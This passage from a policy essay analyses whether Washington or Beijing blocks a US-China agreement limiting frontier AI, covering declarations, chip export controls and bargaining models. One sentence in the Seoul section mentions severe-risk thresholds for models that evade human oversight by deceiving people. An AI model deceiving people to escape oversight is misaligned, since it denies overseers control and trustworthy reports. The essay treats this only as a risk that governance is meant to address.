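The American government would have to make the offer, and the terms would have to bind both countries in the same way. Amodei's waiting period could serve as an example. Each government would forbid its companies to use a new frontier model to build the next one until 60 or 90 days had passed, and evaluators accepted by both sides would work inside the laboratories to check. This limit on development would be specific enough for Beijing to accept or reject.

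A single offer would still be hard to interpret. If both countries waited 90 days for each new model, China would stay roughly as far behind as it was, so a refusal might mean only that Beijing would not accept second place. Washington could also describe an alternative, such as a ceiling on training runs at the level of the best American models, which would let China catch up before the limit constrained it. If China rejected the first offer but accepted the second, its objection would have been to staying behind. If it rejected both, even with inspectors as free to enter American data centres as Chinese ones, the hawks would have evidence of the refusal they now claim. Washington would also have to say beforehand how Chinese compliance would affect the chip controls, because otherwise each side would guess.

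Some advocates want the United States to pause before it negotiates. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for Kokotajlo's group, proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. The United States would resume only if talks failed and the Party seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. The pause would be a costly signal, which in an assurance game may be what a distrustful China is waiting for. But it would also use up the American lead while Beijing decided how to respond, and with a lead of about eight months, Washington could not wait very long.

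Amodei still rejects a pause. In the November follow-up to his letter, he praised the new incident channel but kept the same terms for Beijing, which he had no power to offer.

Beijing would need time as well. In September, reporters asked a Chinese spokesperson for an answer two days after the letter appeared, but the spokesperson could not have committed China to anything. The two governments' first meeting about AI, in 2024, took six months to arrange.

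## The argument that Washington is the main obstacle

Only the American government could make Beijing a serious offer of mutual limits on frontier AI, and it is not known to have made one. Several scholars and analysts conclude that the main obstacle to an agreement is in Washington. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. China has asked for international rules on AI.
2. The United States has refused them.
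3. China would accept rules that bound it if they bound the United States as well.
4. American policy is therefore what blocks an agreement at present.

Economists use the term "binding constraint" for the factor that currently limits a result, so that improving anything else has no effect. If American policy is the binding constraint on an AI agreement, better proof of Chinese sincerity will achieve nothing until that policy changes. But the conclusion also depends on a claim about what China would accept, which people who make this argument often leave out. American refusal is enough to explain why there is no agreement today, but it doesn't show that one would follow if American policy changed.

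### Who blames Washington

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies frontier AI risk at Cambridge, writes in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote that the story of China racing America to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In their essay for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke say American companies also use the story to ask for energy projects and copyrighted training data. They see strong Chinese interest in cooperating on risks, and say Washington is shutting down the opportunity.

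They point out that the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions. They also note that the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to listed organisations. The academy belongs to CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, so Washington penalised one of the bodies it would need for technical talks.

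Other papers make related arguments. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that describes the race narrative as a fiction that many of its promoters stand to profit from. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists Americans who have urged a race, including a congressional advisory commission that proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024. Two of its authors later wrote a paper with Rendall, so those two papers are not independent opinions.

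Paul Triolo blames chip controls more than rhetoric. He argued in The Cairo Review in 2025 that no guardrails can be globally acceptable unless the Chinese government and Chinese companies help write them, and that American policy had blocked this. He also noted that Amodei warned in 2017 that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", years before Amodei favoured chip controls.

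These writers show that some Americans profit from talk of a race. But a claim that benefits a company can still be true, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote before China's five-year plan mentioned AGI. Even if they are right that Beijing isn't racing, it may not want limits. A government that thinks AGI is decades away has little reason to race towards it or to let foreigners inspect its data centres.

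### Who signed what

Since 2023, governments have produced a series of declarations and UN texts on civilian AI. The main ones compare as follows.

| Text or vote | Content | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Recognises risks of frontier AI, calls for cooperation | Signed | Signed |
| American UN resolution, March 2024 | Principles for safe and trustworthy AI | Led it | Co-sponsored |
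| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Shared aims on safety, innovation and inclusion | Signed | Did not sign |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Plans for thresholds of severe risk | Signed | Did not sign |
| Chinese UN resolution, July 2024 | Help for developing countries to build AI capacity | Co-sponsored | Led it |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Signed |
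| UN resolution, August 2025 | Creates a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI | No vote | No vote |
| UN vote on the panel's members, February 2026 | Appoints 40 experts | Against | In favour |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Voluntary cooperation on AI and its benefits | Endorsed | Endorsed |

The claim that Washington refuses global rules has been accurate since Trump returned to office. China Focus recounts that Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety within hours of taking office in January 2025, and that three weeks later his government declined to sign the Paris statement, which 61 countries and blocs signed. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed multilateral oversight.

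The clearest evidence of American refusal is the February 2026 vote on the members of the UN's AI panel. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the members, even though two of them were American. The panel's scientists will write reports about AI's risks and benefits, but they cannot inspect a laboratory or stop a training run. Since the panel would require so little of anyone, Washington was evidently objecting to the UN's involvement itself.

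China Focus slightly overstates the change when it calls this a reversal of the two countries' roles, because their only real difference before 2025 was at the Seoul summit. Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government (2023) presented as an agreement of 28 countries and the EU on the dangers of frontier AI, and in 2024 each backed the other's UN resolution.

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is hard to reconcile with the argument that Washington is the main obstacle. It names the United States among its parties, while China took part in the talks but did not sign. The signatories agreed to develop a common threshold at which a model's abilities would pose a severe risk without safeguards, according to The Independent. Examples were models that help someone get biological weapons or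 that evade human oversight by deceiving people. This agreement came closer to the scientists' red lines than anything else in the table.

Beijing may have disliked the thresholds or the setting. A smaller group had met the day before to agree on the Seoul Declaration. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists only ten countries and the EU, so China's absence from that text means little. But 27 countries and the EU signed the ministerial statement, including several that are not close American allies. Washington was willing to discuss dangerous capabilities in a multilateral text, and Beijing did not sign it. This is one case from 2024, and China's technical bodies have written much more about such dangers since then, but it still counts against the idea that China had been waiting for an American partner all along.

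The texts China has signed set no cap on training and require no inspections. Britain also refused to sign the Paris statement, partly because it thought the text did not adequately address global governance and national security. In New Delhi the Trump administration joined China and more than 80 other countries in endorsing a voluntary declaration, so it will sign a multilateral text on AI that commits it to very little. China has signed more of these texts than the United States since 2025, but signatures measure attitudes to multilateral diplomacy much better than willingness to limit frontier AI. They are also a poor guide on military AI, where both governments have stayed out of the most recent texts.

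### What Trump and Bessent want

In 2026 American leaders spoke about AI mainly as a contest with China. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in New York in June that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us". He ranked this above safety and job losses, according to Seth (2026) in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. He added that China was willing to talk only because the United States was ahead, "so we have to stay ahead".

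Trump was blunter. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's letter, he posted that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". According to Forlini, he also phoned Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, while Huang was on stage. Huang put him on speaker, and Trump told the audience that whatever Amodei had said "won't stop our progress". ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes him telling reporters in Ireland the same month that "whoever wins with AI wins".

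At the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management. He then vowed to oppose regulation that would "control and stifle" it, saying "we won't allow that to happen, frankly".

News organisations disagree about one important word in that vow. A Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". The Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust". EconoTimes also reported that he opposed global rules. "Globalist" seems more likely, given those two accounts and Trump's usual vocabulary.

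If Trump said "robust", he ruled out strong rules of any kind, including American ones. "Globalist" usually refers to bodies like the UN, and he might not apply it to a bargain he struck with Xi himself. According to the Chinese summary of their meeting that day, Trump called for cooperation on superintelligence. So his speech did not quite rule out mutual limits, although his remarks in September make it hard to believe that he wants any slowdown.

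### Congress and the public

Some politicians in Washington disagree with him. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. That September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models for federal testing before release. In April 2026 Senator Sanders gave two Chinese scientists a platform to discuss runaway AI.

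Polls suggest that voters are closer to these senators than to the president. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent of Americans said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 percent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible. In another survey that year, 64 percent wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or none ever, though the survey was conducted for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for that policy.

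Neither finding measures support for a deal with China. Someone can want safer American products and still object to Chinese inspectors in an American data centre. Much of Congress is more hawkish on China than Trump is. The House has passed a bill by the Republican Michael Lawler to extend export controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent remotely. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that senators have proposed tracking AI chips and reviewing licences to sell them to China.

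Congress could also make an American promise hard to keep. A formal treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate, which rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president can drop it, as Trump dropped Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. A Chinese leader ready to accept limits would have to consider whether they would still bind the United States after the next election.

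### The chip rule of November 2026

Washington's export controls stop China from buying the most advanced American AI chips, but until recently Chinese companies could rent them in other countries' data centres. In mid-November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the main changes. Data centres now need an American licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Most shipments of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence, because American officials think smugglers may divert them from there.

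The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The timing probably had more to do with a scandal in the United States than with the summit. Huang had resigned from Nvidia the week before, after scrutiny of his links to a Chinese executive who had once led a Singapore company. American officials suspect that company of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and hawks in Congress were demanding action.

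Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun described the rule as economic coercion that went against "common understandings reached by the two sides", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In these accounts, neither ministry names the promise it thinks Washington broke. Beijing may have exaggerated what Trump had agreed to, or the leaders may have agreed to something so vague that each side could interpret it as it liked.

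The rule's authorship gives Beijing another reason for suspicion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who proposed an AI incident channel to China in September, was therefore also responsible for a new restriction on Chinese AI two months later. He may see no conflict between limiting accidents and preserving the American lead, but a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington wants safety talks only as long as they don't threaten that lead.

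This matters most if the two countries are in an assurance game. A chip rule like this should make Beijing expect less American restraint, because a government that works this hard to stay ahead looks less likely to give up its lead. But the rule does not directly show whether America would slow its own laboratories, and its effect on Beijing's expectations is unclear, since Xi still proposed coordination on AI when he met Trump. Triolo predicted that American policy would prevent an international safety regime, and none exists, though the controls have not prevented talks.

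### Could Washington trade the controls away?

Supporters of chip controls think they can help bring about a deal. They argue that if Washington lifted the controls before negotiations, it would have nothing left to offer. If Chinese companies could buy all the chips they wanted, Beijing would also have a better chance of winning the race and less reason to stop it. These supporters want to keep the controls until China accepts limits, then lift them as part of its reward.

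Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that the controls are worth that much, arguing that they will largely fail to slow Chinese AI on their own and that smuggling has undermined them. The paper came out in April, before the rule on remote access, which may have made the controls more effective. Beijing's complaints suggest that the controls do hurt China, though Beijing could easily complain even if they didn't.

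The bigger difficulty is that China might not believe an American promise to lift chip export controls. If Beijing saw only a 30 percent chance that Washington would keep its word, the offer would be worth only 30 percent as much to it as certain access to the chips. American policy has given Beijing reasons for doubt. The government banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed itself that summer. It later allowed conditional sales of the stronger H200, then tightened the rules on remote access in November 2026. If the Senate's proposal for Congress to review chip licences became law, the president could promise even less.

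Washington has also not told Beijing what limits on AI would get the controls lifted. Bessent says the United States must stay ahead to keep China talking. If staying ahead is also the purpose of the talks, Washington would never trade its lead for a deal, and the controls are a way to win rather than a bargaining chip. A hawk may be content with that, but he can't also cite the controls as preparation for an agreement.

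One part of the control system could help with a treaty. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised places. The technology would be designed to catch smugglers, but inspectors enforcing a cap on training would need something similar to find undeclared data centres. China would be unlikely to accept such tracking if it applied only to Chinese buyers, but it might consider a system that also covered American data centres.

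### Rules that Beijing may never have to obey

The main objection to blaming Washington is that China can safely call for rules it expects the United States to reject. Doing so earns China goodwill in developing countries and makes Washington look irresponsible, without China having to accept inspections.

A little algebra shows when this would pay. Let *R* be the goodwill that Beijing gains by endorsing a rule, *L* what it would lose if the rule came into force, and *q* the chance that Washington accepts. A government that does not want the rule will still endorse it whenever

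*R* > *q* × *L*.

Suppose the goodwill is worth 2 and real limits would mean a loss of 50. If Beijing sees a 1 percent chance that Trump will agree, the expected loss from endorsing is only 0.5, so even an unwilling government should endorse. At a 20 percent chance the expected loss is 10, and an unwilling government would stay silent or add conditions. A willing government would endorse the rule in both cases. So outsiders can tell a willing government from an unwilling one only when American agreement is a real possibility.

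Because the United States has refused mutual limits, China's willingness to accept them is untested. People who blame Washington cannot use Xi's speeches as proof that China would accept limits, because Trump's refusal means Xi can make those speeches with little risk of having to act on them. Hawks cannot claim that China has refused limits either, because it has not received an offer.

Cold War leaders sometimes tested such bluffs by accepting them. In May 1955 the Soviet Union accepted large parts of a Western disarmament plan, and a few months later the United States put its earlier proposals on hold. In November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel new missiles in Europe if Moscow scrapped its own medium-range missiles. Some of the offer's supporters expected Moscow to refuse, and it did. But six years later Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the idea, and the two countries signed a treaty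 that eliminated this class of missiles and let each inspect the other's sites. An offer made partly for show can still bind the country that made it, but nobody could have known which of these two would do so until the other side accepted.

If Washington made a specific offer, such as an equal cap on training runs with inspectors in both countries, Beijing would have to make a similar choice. Its likely replies would mean different things.

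| China's reply | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Accepts the cap and the inspectors | Willing to limit development, on these terms at least |
| Accepts the cap but not the inspectors | Wants American restraint, and either plans to cheat or fears spying |
| Asks for chips in return | Willing at a price, or mainly interested in chips |
| Refers the proposal to the UN | Probably playing for time |
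| Refuses and suggests nothing else | Unwilling, as the hawks say |

Some of these replies would need a second round of talks. If China asked for chips, releasing them in stages would help show whether it wanted anything else. If it objected to the inspectors, the two sides could try methods that reveal less about military sites.

The United States would give up fairly little by making the offer. It could propose a cap that took effect only after China had signed and admitted inspectors, so American companies would not have to slow down while Beijing decided. Washington could also set a deadline for the talks, since hawks can object that long negotiations might weaken support for chip controls and that China might drag them out for that reason. It would be harder for Washington to mean the offer and convince Beijing that it did. Trump has so often said he opposes a slowdown that Beijing might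 take a sudden proposal for a trick, and American companies would have to accept foreign inspectors too.

### Two unwilling capitals

Some observers think both governments are obstacles. Forlini wrote before the September summit that Trump and Xi had each rejected a slowdown. That overstates what China's spokesperson had said, but it may describe Xi's view correctly. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries have an interest in avoiding catastrophe but also value AI for global competition. She thinks this makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

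Whether Washington is the *main* obstacle depends on the chance that the United States makes a serious offer (*a*) and the chance that China accepts one (*b*). If an agreement has to begin with an American offer, its chance is *a* × *b*. If, for illustration, *a* is 5 percent and *b* is 20 percent, the chance of an agreement is 1 percent. A guaranteed American offer would raise it to 20 percent, while guaranteed Chinese acceptance would raise it only to 5 percent, so Washington is the bigger obstacle. But even with a guaranteed offer, an agreement would still fail 80 percent of the time. And if *b* is also 5 percent, neither capital is the main obstacle. People who call Washington the main obstacle are therefore assuming that *b* is larger than *a*, but the dispute is about how large *b* is.

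The evidence that Washington opposes mutual limits is much clearer than the evidence on whether Beijing would accept them. American leaders say openly that they want to win and that they oppose global rules. Beijing's silence about caps, its absence from the Seoul statement and its support for open models point against its willingness to accept limits, while its officials' growing attention to loss of control points toward it. Washington seems to be the more visible obstacle today, but it is still unknown whether it is the larger one.

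The two numbers also affect each other. Bessent says that America can't pause because China won't, so a low estimate of *b* keeps *a* low. Chinese leaders see an American government that rejects rules and tightens chip controls, and they have little reason to prepare their companies or their army for a deal that nobody is offering. In an assurance game, both governments could be unwilling only because each expects the other to be.

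Either government could test the other by making a specific proposal. If China proposed an equal cap with inspections in both countries, Trump would have to respond to that proposal instead of denouncing global regulation in general.
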